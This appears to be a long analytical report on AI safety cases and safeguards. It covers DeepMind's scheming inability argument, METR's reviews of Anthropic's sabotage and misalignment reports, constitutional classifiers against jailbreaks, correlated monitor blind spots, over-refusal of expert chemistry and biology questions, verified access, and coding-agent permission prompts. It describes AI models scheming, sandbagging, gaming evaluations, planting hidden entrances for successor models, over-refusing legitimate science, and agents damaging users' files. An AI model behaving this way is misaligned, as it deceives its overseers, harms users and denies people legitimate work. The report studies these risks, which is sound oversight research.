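Suppose a developer gives a model 300 chances to get harmful code past a reviewer, and the model fails every time. The developer can truthfully report that it found no evidence the model can do this, and also that it cannot rule out a success rate of up to 1%. The first statement is enough to justify release under default-allow, but the second is enough to prevent it under default-deny with a limit of 0.1%. If the model failed in all of 3,000 tests, the developer would meet that limit, and both rules would allow release.

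Default-allow and default-deny differ most when a developer has done little testing. A developer that runs no tests finds no evidence of danger, so default-allow gives it a reason not to test. Under default-deny, the same developer could not use its model because it would have no evidence of safety to submit.

Some companies have released a model with extra protection when they could not prove that it was safe without it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stronger safeguards against misuse for weapons because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Two months later, OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards, treating it as highly capable in biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies accepted that the burden of proof was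 theirs. Their approach is reasonable if the protection works, but the developer then needs a second argument to show that it does.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an inability argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has three steps:

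1. To cause severe harm when used inside the company, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

A developer who uses this argument does not need to prove what the model's aims are, which is much harder than testing what it can do. For step 1, DeepMind cited expert opinion and its own analysis of how a model might do harm. For step 2, it designed tests of both abilities and published them for others to use.

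*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that aims for a case with no remaining credible doubts that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone to avoid groupthink, and the team tried to show that the model was not safe to use. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise took little part.

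The reviewers could not tell exactly what DeepMind claimed to have ruled out, because the case didn't define severe harm. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and left society to set the threshold. Barrett and colleagues argue that the developer has to state a threshold until society agrees on one. For their review, they counted an incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The case was also vague about where the company would use the model. "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, whose roughly 185,000 employees run services such as Android, Gmail and Search.

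The reviewers then looked for counter-examples to step 1. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change that nobody was trying to hide got past ordinary checks and reached a system that could do great damage. A misaligned model might therefore not need exceptional stealth to get such a change accepted.

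How much these examples prove depends on the definition that DeepMind left out. CrowdStrike's failure meets the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but Knight Capital's loss doesn't, and possibly neither counts as significant harm to humanity. Both were accidents, whereas a model that intended harm would have to make its change look ordinary. That takes some stealth, though perhaps much less than the most skilled humans have. So the examples cast serious doubt on step 1, though they don't show that Gemini could cause severe harm. DeepMind had supported its claim about stealth mainly by briefly comparing AIs to human employees, whom ordinary oversight has usually stopped from sabotaging their companies. The reviewers replied that AIs work faster than employees, produce more than people can check, and may all make the same mistake at once.

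On step 2, the reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support for the claim that Gemini could not reliably do the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not shown that Gemini wasn't sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose.

Step 2 of the argument requires only that one ability be missing, so a developer could stop after finding poor results on one set of tests. Requiring poor results on both sets would clear fewer dangerous models by mistake. DeepMind tested for both abilities and reliably found neither, so its evidence was better than its argument required. But a model that sandbagged could do badly on both sets, so the second set would add little protection against sandbagging.

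DeepMind itself listed several defeaters, some of them about human oversight. It called them important but expected the case to hold for the near future. It did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable. Barrett and colleagues found the case incomplete and said that nobody could accept the residual risk, or judge how confident to be in the case's conclusion, until DeepMind addressed the defeaters.

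DeepMind also limited the case to Gemini's immediate successors over the next four months. The limit is sensible because developers are working to make models better at planning and more aware of their situation, and those abilities also make scheming easier. However, a three-month review would use up most of that time.

Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's case as if it had supported a decision to deploy the model, but they could not determine whether it had, and DeepMind may have intended it as research. They praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weaknesses, and wrote that the gaps reflect the state of the field. Reviewers could criticize the argument in such detail only because DeepMind had published it. Treating every published gap as a scandal would discourage companies from publishing, since a company that offers only a vague assurance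 gives reviewers much less to criticize.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

The first concerned sabotage. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. The report went through nine ways this could happen, such as a model leaving a hidden entrance in software for a later model to use, or corrupting the data used to train its successors. It also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4:

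- It is unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that the model might do "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down, so people reading its written reasoning would see nothing wrong. It also disputed Anthropic's view that a misaligned model would gain little from hiding its abilities, since such a model might want to wait for a better opportunity. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on experience with earlier models and this model's limited abilities. An earlier draft of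 the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them in the report.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main doubt was that the model might have recognized the tests and behaved better during them, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions.

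The May 2026 review shows most clearly how a reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey about its staff's use of Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

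METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A claim can be true even if the person making it argues badly. A court that held Anthropic to its burden of proof would have ruled against the company, but a reviewer estimating the size of the risk can use any evidence.

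However, some of that other evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. The months without reports of trouble can justify continuing to use the model, but they could not have justified releasing it. And the lack of reports is good evidence only if someone would have noticed such automation and made it public.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much longer and covers several kinds of risk. On misalignment, it argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the report raised the misalignment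 risk from "very low" to "low". It also notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result. The gap was a defeater that nobody had found while the models were in use.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

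Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk, which limits how much their agreement is worth.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The outcome therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. A plausible case that the models have crossed the threshold is enough to defeat Anthropic's claim if Anthropic has to show that they are below it, but is not enough if a critic has to show that they have crossed it.

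The terms on which METR worked varied from one review to the next.

| Review | Evidence METR saw | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (METR) | Unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review, sample data, written answers and staff interviews | METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of key assumptions |
| March 2026 (METR) | Unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public one, and answers to more than two dozen questions | METR published reviews of both versions of the report |
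| May 2026 (METR) | Further non-public material, some of it from an earlier review | METR published reviews of both the original report and the planned changes |
| October 2026 (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither; METR made minor changes after its comments |
| November 2026 (METR) | Private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so and whether its findings depended on it |

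In 2025, Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's own report. METR found them reasonable because they covered technical details that might help competitors or people planning misuse. By November 2026, redaction had become a bigger problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the November review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed in general terms what it had to leave out. But much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation, and readers can't check which is right.

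A company that chooses its reviewers might choose lenient ones, or none. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

### Evidence that isn't ready for verification

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

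Cotra therefore wants companies and outside researchers to produce far more evidence before anyone tries to certify a conclusion. Outside investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the data as possible. Companies learn about each other mostly from what is public, so publication would let them copy each other's safety methods. It would also let scientists who don't profit from faster AI development join the debate about standards, and help readers tell whether an evaluator had done good work or had just been friendly to the company.

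DeepMind leaves "severe harm" undefined, which makes its claim too vague to verify. Anthropic's redactions in November show how hard it will be to publish the evidence. Barrett and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer states that confidential evidence exists, explains what it contributes to the argument, and shows it to trusted reviewers where possible. This protects trade secrets, but the public then has to trust the reviewers' judgment, which Cotra wants to avoid.

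Supporters of safety cases could reply that vague claims and missing evidence are reasons to rule against the developer. Under default-deny, a company that can't state its claim clearly hasn't met its burden and shouldn't use the model for anything that depends on that claim. Cotra agrees that companies should slow down when they need to, but argues that lasting risk reduction will probably require industry-wide standards. Writing good standards requires better evidence, so the two proposals complement each other. A strict default would give companies a reason to produce evidence, and published evidence would help regulators decide what the default should require.

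### When the case falls short

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer only if a failed case has consequences. In Britain, a company may not operate an offshore oil platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The government introduced that rule after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what happens if the proof fails. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation. According to Calvin, the third version of Anthropic's safety framework dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic also wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance that places no binding limits on how it uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,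 defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also argues that the company can raise industry standards much more effectively if it stays at the frontier, which it couldn't do if it stopped while competitors continued. That is a serious argument against stopping alone, but the burden of proof doesn't constrain a company very much if the company can decide what happens after its own case fails.

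Laws could take that decision away from the company, but none of the main ones requires a developer to prove safety to a regulator before using a model.

| Law or bill | Who must show what | Does use continue meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Yes |
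| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Large developers meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year | Yes, between audits |
| European Union's AI Act | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks; the European Commission can evaluate the models itself | Yes, unless the Commission restricts the model |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | The government shows a grave, imminent threat | Yes, until the government shows it |

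Under SB 53, a developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The summary doesn't have to convince the state. A weak argument like the one METR criticized in May 2026 could therefore be lawful as long as it wasn't misleading. The state would have to prove a violation before a court could impose a fine.

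The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. The Act does include the kind of definition that DeepMind's case lacked. Barrett and colleagues cite its threshold of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is small for the developers the law covers, since it applies only to those with $500 million in annual revenue.

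The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can check evidence that a company would otherwise keep to itself. But an annual audit may come many months after a release, and companies now release new models several times a year.

The European rules come closest to a safety case. The AI Act's voluntary code of practice asks developers to report to the European Commission why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Developers don't need to wait for approval before release, and the model stays in use unless the Commission acts. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of their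 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in 2026, would put the burden on the government and set a very high standard of proof. Mowshowitz reports Calvin's objection that the bill would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model and would override significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. A high standard protects companies from officials who might block a model for political reasons, and avoids delaying useful products. However, the government would have to prove the threat largely with evidence that the company holds. A review that found the company's safety argument far from adequate would not be enough to block the model, because a bad safety argument doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent.

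## How do constitutional classifiers decide which requests to refuse?

People send a released model far more requests than anyone could review, so developers leave most decisions to automatic filters. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's response, a pair of separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. The paper focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on almost every question in a subject and so could let an amateur get help with every step of making a chemical or biological weapon.

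### From written rules to a threshold

Anthropic built the filter in five steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", which consists of two lists in ordinary language. For a filter against chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household cleaners.
2. A language model that has had no training in refusing writes requests on the topics in both lists, along with answers to them.
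3. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks.
4. They train two classifiers on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless text. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the reply as the main model writes it, and after each word or part of a word it estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful.
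5. If either classifier's score passes its threshold, the system blocks the request or cuts off the reply.

To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of values and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding limits on false refusals. For example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on a public collection of longer chats with real users. Anthropic set no such limit on missed harms and accepted however many resulted.

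The filter therefore allows nearly everything people ask by default. A question about taxes or poetry goes through unless its score exceeds the threshold. The permitted list for chemical weapons includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as insider trading and counterfeiting, because this filter leaves those to the main model's training.

The standard is much stricter within the forbidden subject, and the user bears the burden of proof when text is unintelligible. The input classifier is instructed to flag any conversation it can't understand at all and to pass one with nothing strange about it. Someone who writes to the model in a private code will therefore be blocked, even if the message is a birthday greeting.

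The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one. Sharma and colleagues found that including training examples generated from the permitted list improved the classifiers' detection of jailbreaks by more than 40% at the same rate of false refusals.

Harmless training examples help a classifier catch harmful requests because they let its designers set a lower threshold for refusal. Suppose a classifier gives a school chemistry lesson and weapons instructions the same score of 0.7. To keep false refusals under the cap, its designers have to set the threshold above 0.7, which lets the weapons instructions through. If training on harmless examples lowers the lesson's score to 0.1, the designers can lower the threshold to 0.5 and block the instructions.

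### The 2025 results

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No single jailbreak got all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, the most successful participant got six, using several jailbreaks.

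The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, and a filter that refuses so many requests will be hard to get past.

Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version with a longer permitted list, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

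These figures come from different systems, so they don't show that one filter could withstand thousands of hours of human attack while refusing very little. Humans attacked the prototype, while the improved version faced only automated attacks. The 0.38-point figure also covers only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of subjects, the refusal rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

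### Why experts meet more refusals

A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Sharma and colleagues measured the improved chemical-weapons filter on four kinds of harmless or mostly harmless text.

| Text | Refusals due to the filter |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a test of school and college knowledge | 1.50% |
| Ordinary users' chats about chemistry | 3.4% |
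| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test at graduate level | 26.05% |

Suppose 1% of all requests are graduate-level chemistry questions, and the filter refuses 26% of those and 0.1% of everything else. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses 26 of the 100 chemistry questions and about 10 of the other 9,900. The average refusal rate is only 0.36%, but nearly three-quarters of the refused requests are chemistry questions. If refusals are independent, a chemist who asks ten such questions in a day has about a 5% chance of having none refused.

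Part of the problem is the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes that caught the same share of jailbreaks, the larger ones generally refused fewer of the exam questions. A better classifier can't solve the whole problem, though, because a researcher developing a vaccine and someone developing a weapon may need to ask the same question.

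### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next version. Further testing had exposed weaknesses in checking requests and replies separately, so the new classifier reads each reply together with the request that led to it. This made the classifier harder to beat but increased the computation it needs by half.

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a first stage called a probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from the main model's internal activity. The system has already calculated that activity, so the probe adds almost no work. The probe scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then decides based on a weighted average of the two scores. Like the first filter in Claude Code's auto mode, the probe can often flag harmless conversations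 without annoying users, because a flag only leads to a closer check.

| System | Traffic refused | Computing cost, compared with the previous generation | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Request and reply read together | 0.038% | 150% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final version, with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 |

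The final version's refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the filter running in the background. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which suggests that refusals fell by almost nine-tenths. But the previous generation in their own table refused only 0.073%, so a fairer estimate is a fall of about a third. The saving in computing is much larger, and it matters in practice because a company is more likely to run a filter on everything if doing so takes little computing.

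The evidence that the final version is harder to beat is weaker than it looks in the table. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version. But experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

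Experts may still receive a disproportionate share of the remaining refusals. In a separate comparison, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

### Two filters with the same blind spot

A filter is useful only when it blocks a request that the main model would have answered. Suppose people send 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 80 of them on its own. If a filter catches 76 of those 80 and 4 of the other 20, its developer can report that it catches 80% of harmful requests, although it prevents only 4 of the 20 harmful answers the model would have given.

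Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven publicly documented filters. Some read the text of a request, and others read the main model's internal activity. Karne set each filter to flag 1% of harmless requests, then tested it on several versions of 647 harmful ones. Every filter caught requests that the model refused more often than requests that the model answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4 for the text filters and up to 5.3 for the others. The filters and the model had learned to rely on some of the same surface features, so they tended to miss the same requests.

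Adding a second filter therefore helps much less than one might expect. If two filters each missed 20% of harmful requests independently, only 4% would get past both. If they tend to miss the same requests, as many as 20% will get past both, and the second filter will still add false refusals. On 344 harmful requests that the model answered, Karne's best single filter missed 153. All seven together missed 184, because each had to be less sensitive to keep the total false-positive rate at 1%. When each filter was allowed its own 1% rate, the best pair missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. A single filter loosened to the same 1.8% missed 116, only eight more.

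Better training examples helped more than extra filters. Karne retrained one filter on harmful and harmless requests written in matching styles, and the share of requests it caught, among those the model answered, rose from 24% to 89%. When only the harmful requests were in those styles, it caught 98% but also flagged 16% of harmless requests in one of the styles. This supports Anthropic's finding about the permitted list, since a classifier needs examples of how people write both harmless and harmful requests about a subject.

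After retraining, the filter also flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a computer process, up from 0.4%. Another round of matched examples, combined with a penalty for changing the scores of harmless text, roughly halved the 9% rate.

Karne didn't test Anthropic's classifiers, and the 2025 results partly address the criticism. The model's own refusals blocked 14% of jailbreaks, and adding the classifiers raised that to 95%. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe and classifier stopped more attacks at the same rate of false refusals. They chose each combination's weights using the same attacks they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well. Together, the two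 papers suggest that a developer should choose a second filter whose mistakes differ from the first's, and test it on requests that get past the first.

### Fewer false refusals without more misses

Moving a filter's threshold to reduce false refusals makes the filter miss more harm, and vice versa. A filter that is better at telling harmful from harmless requests can reduce false refusals without missing more harm.

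In an example from biosecurity, *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) asked three Claude models to screen 844 protein sequences, of which 482 were safe stand-ins for dangerous toxins and 362 were benign. The models could allow or flag each sequence, but two of them often refused to assess it. The last two columns of the table count those refusals as blocks.

| Model | Toxin stand-ins declined | Benign sequences declined | Toxin stand-ins blocked | Benign sequences blocked |
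|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 83.2% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.3% | 6.6% | 83.0% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |

Sonnet and Opus blocked almost the same share of toxin stand-ins, but Sonnet blocked nearly five times as many benign sequences. A biologist using Sonnet would have faced those extra refusals for almost no gain in safety. A refusal from Opus was also stronger evidence that a sequence was a toxin stand-in, because Opus was 11.5 times as likely to decline a toxin stand-in as a benign sequence, while Sonnet was only 2.2 times as likely. A low rate of false refusals can also mean that a model detects nothing, as with Haiku.

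A refusal doesn't show that a model recognized a toxin. Sonnet assessed 83 of the toxin stand-ins and flagged only 2, so its refusals probably depended more on the type of request than on the sequence. All three models come from one developer, and Ali and colleagues had them act as screeners, which isn't how most people use them. Ali and colleagues also built a small classifier for the task, and it did better than any of the three models. It caught 98.8% of the toxin stand-ins at Opus's false-positive rate of 8.0%.

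### Closing a whole subject

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company applied default-deny to a whole subject when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, blocking almost all biology queries. Tests had shown that the model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, and Anthropic didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones. Waiting for one would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

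A blocked user still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Fable 5 also handed off certain requests about cybersecurity, chemistry and copying the model's abilities. This fallback makes a false refusal less harmful, which justifies a stricter filter. If a user would lose an hour of work to a refusal but only ten minutes to a weaker answer, *R* is a sixth as large, and the probability of harm at which the overseer should block falls by about the same factor. The fallback doesn't help a scientist whose question only the stronger model can answer.

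Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions had a fallback, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Even so, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked experts to comment on it, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Most of the gain went to people asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework, and to doctors and nurses. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends), but doesn't say how many it misses. Without that figure, readers can't tell from the 85% drop whether the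 classifier improved or just became more lenient.

The filter still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that biologists and chemists would have to keep using the weaker Opus models for professional work. These refusals are deliberate. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A filter that reads only the request can't determine how the scientist plans to use the answer.

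### Proving who you are

Verified access adds evidence about the person making the request. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict filters. Vetted organizations can apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biology research with fewer restrictions.

Asking for proof helps because criminals are rarer among people who can supply it. Suppose a missed harm is 10,000 times as bad as a false refusal, so the overseer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. If 1 in 1,000 people who ask for help testing a break-in technique is a criminal, the overseer should block them all. Now suppose the overseer asks for proof of professional work, which 80% of honest testers can supply but only 5% of criminals can fake. Among those who supply it, the chance of harm falls to about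 1 in 16,000, so the overseer can allow requests it would otherwise block.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access and puts the burden of proof on the applicant at each.

| Level | Typical work | Who may apply | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analyzing malware, confirming and ranking security flaws | Individuals and organizations on paid plans | Identity, a description of their security work, basic account security |
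| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Also professional credentials or past work, background checks, tighter security |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test such systems; the U.S. government takes part in the review |

Applicants have to prove more when the potential harm is higher. To get Red Team access without a recognized accreditation, a small testing firm needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. The account-security rules matter because proof of identity does little good if a thief can use the account.

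Verification changes the default, but the classifier still judges each request from an approved user. Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data, and warns approved users that the filters may still block some legitimate work.

### Fairness and privacy

Honest testers who can't supply the proof remain blocked. Forrester argues that Mythos, which requires both approval and a large budget, widens the divide between haves and have-nots in cybersecurity. People on Claude's free plan can't apply, and individuals can't get more than Defense access, however skilled they are. Nationality has also mattered. Digit.fyi reported that after an interruption in access to Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it first to a group of U.S. organizations that the government had approved on June 26, 2026, while partners elsewhere waited.

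Anthropic can reply that most people don't need special access. The general models will review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software can apply for Defense access, and the company aims to decide within two days. Blocking everyone would be more equal, but it would leave defenders worse off without helping the people who are excluded now. This is a good argument for having a program, but not for every rule in it. A skilled researcher who works alone is harder to check than one with an employer, but may be as trustworthy.

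Anthropic publishes its criteria, but applicants who meet them aren't guaranteed approval, and the company can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

The privacy objection is that people have to give up a lot of information to ask a question. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original government photo ID and rejects scans, digital IDs, student cards and employee badges. An outside company, Persona, processes the data under rules Anthropic sets. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' prompts and the model's replies for 30 days by default to check for misuse. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* describes strong identity checks as appropriate for high-risk uses but warns that they may make AI services harder to use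 and less accessible.

One reply is that people who don't want special access can avoid the program's checks. Another is that keeping records lets Anthropic relax its filters, because it can look for misuse afterwards instead of blocking every doubtful request. Anthropic is also developing a system that would run the safety checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure, and some organizations already exempt from data retention can remain so in the meantime. Individual researchers who join the program have to let Anthropic keep their data.

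## Who must justify an agent's next action while it is working?

A coding agent may propose hundreds of actions in an afternoon, and some of them can do damage as soon as they run. At first, Claude Code asked the user to approve almost all of them, and it did nothing if the user didn't answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the March 2026 announcement of an automated monitor, calls those earlier settings "purposefully conservative".

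### What became of asking every time

Anthropic reported that users were approving 97% of these prompts by August 2026, up from 93% in its earlier figures. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all actions. People may also reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans and previews of file changes are much more informative than most permission prompts, which show only a raw command on a single line. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

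Users' settings are better evidence that many had stopped reviewing, because those users had changed the system from default-deny to default-allow. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

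*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

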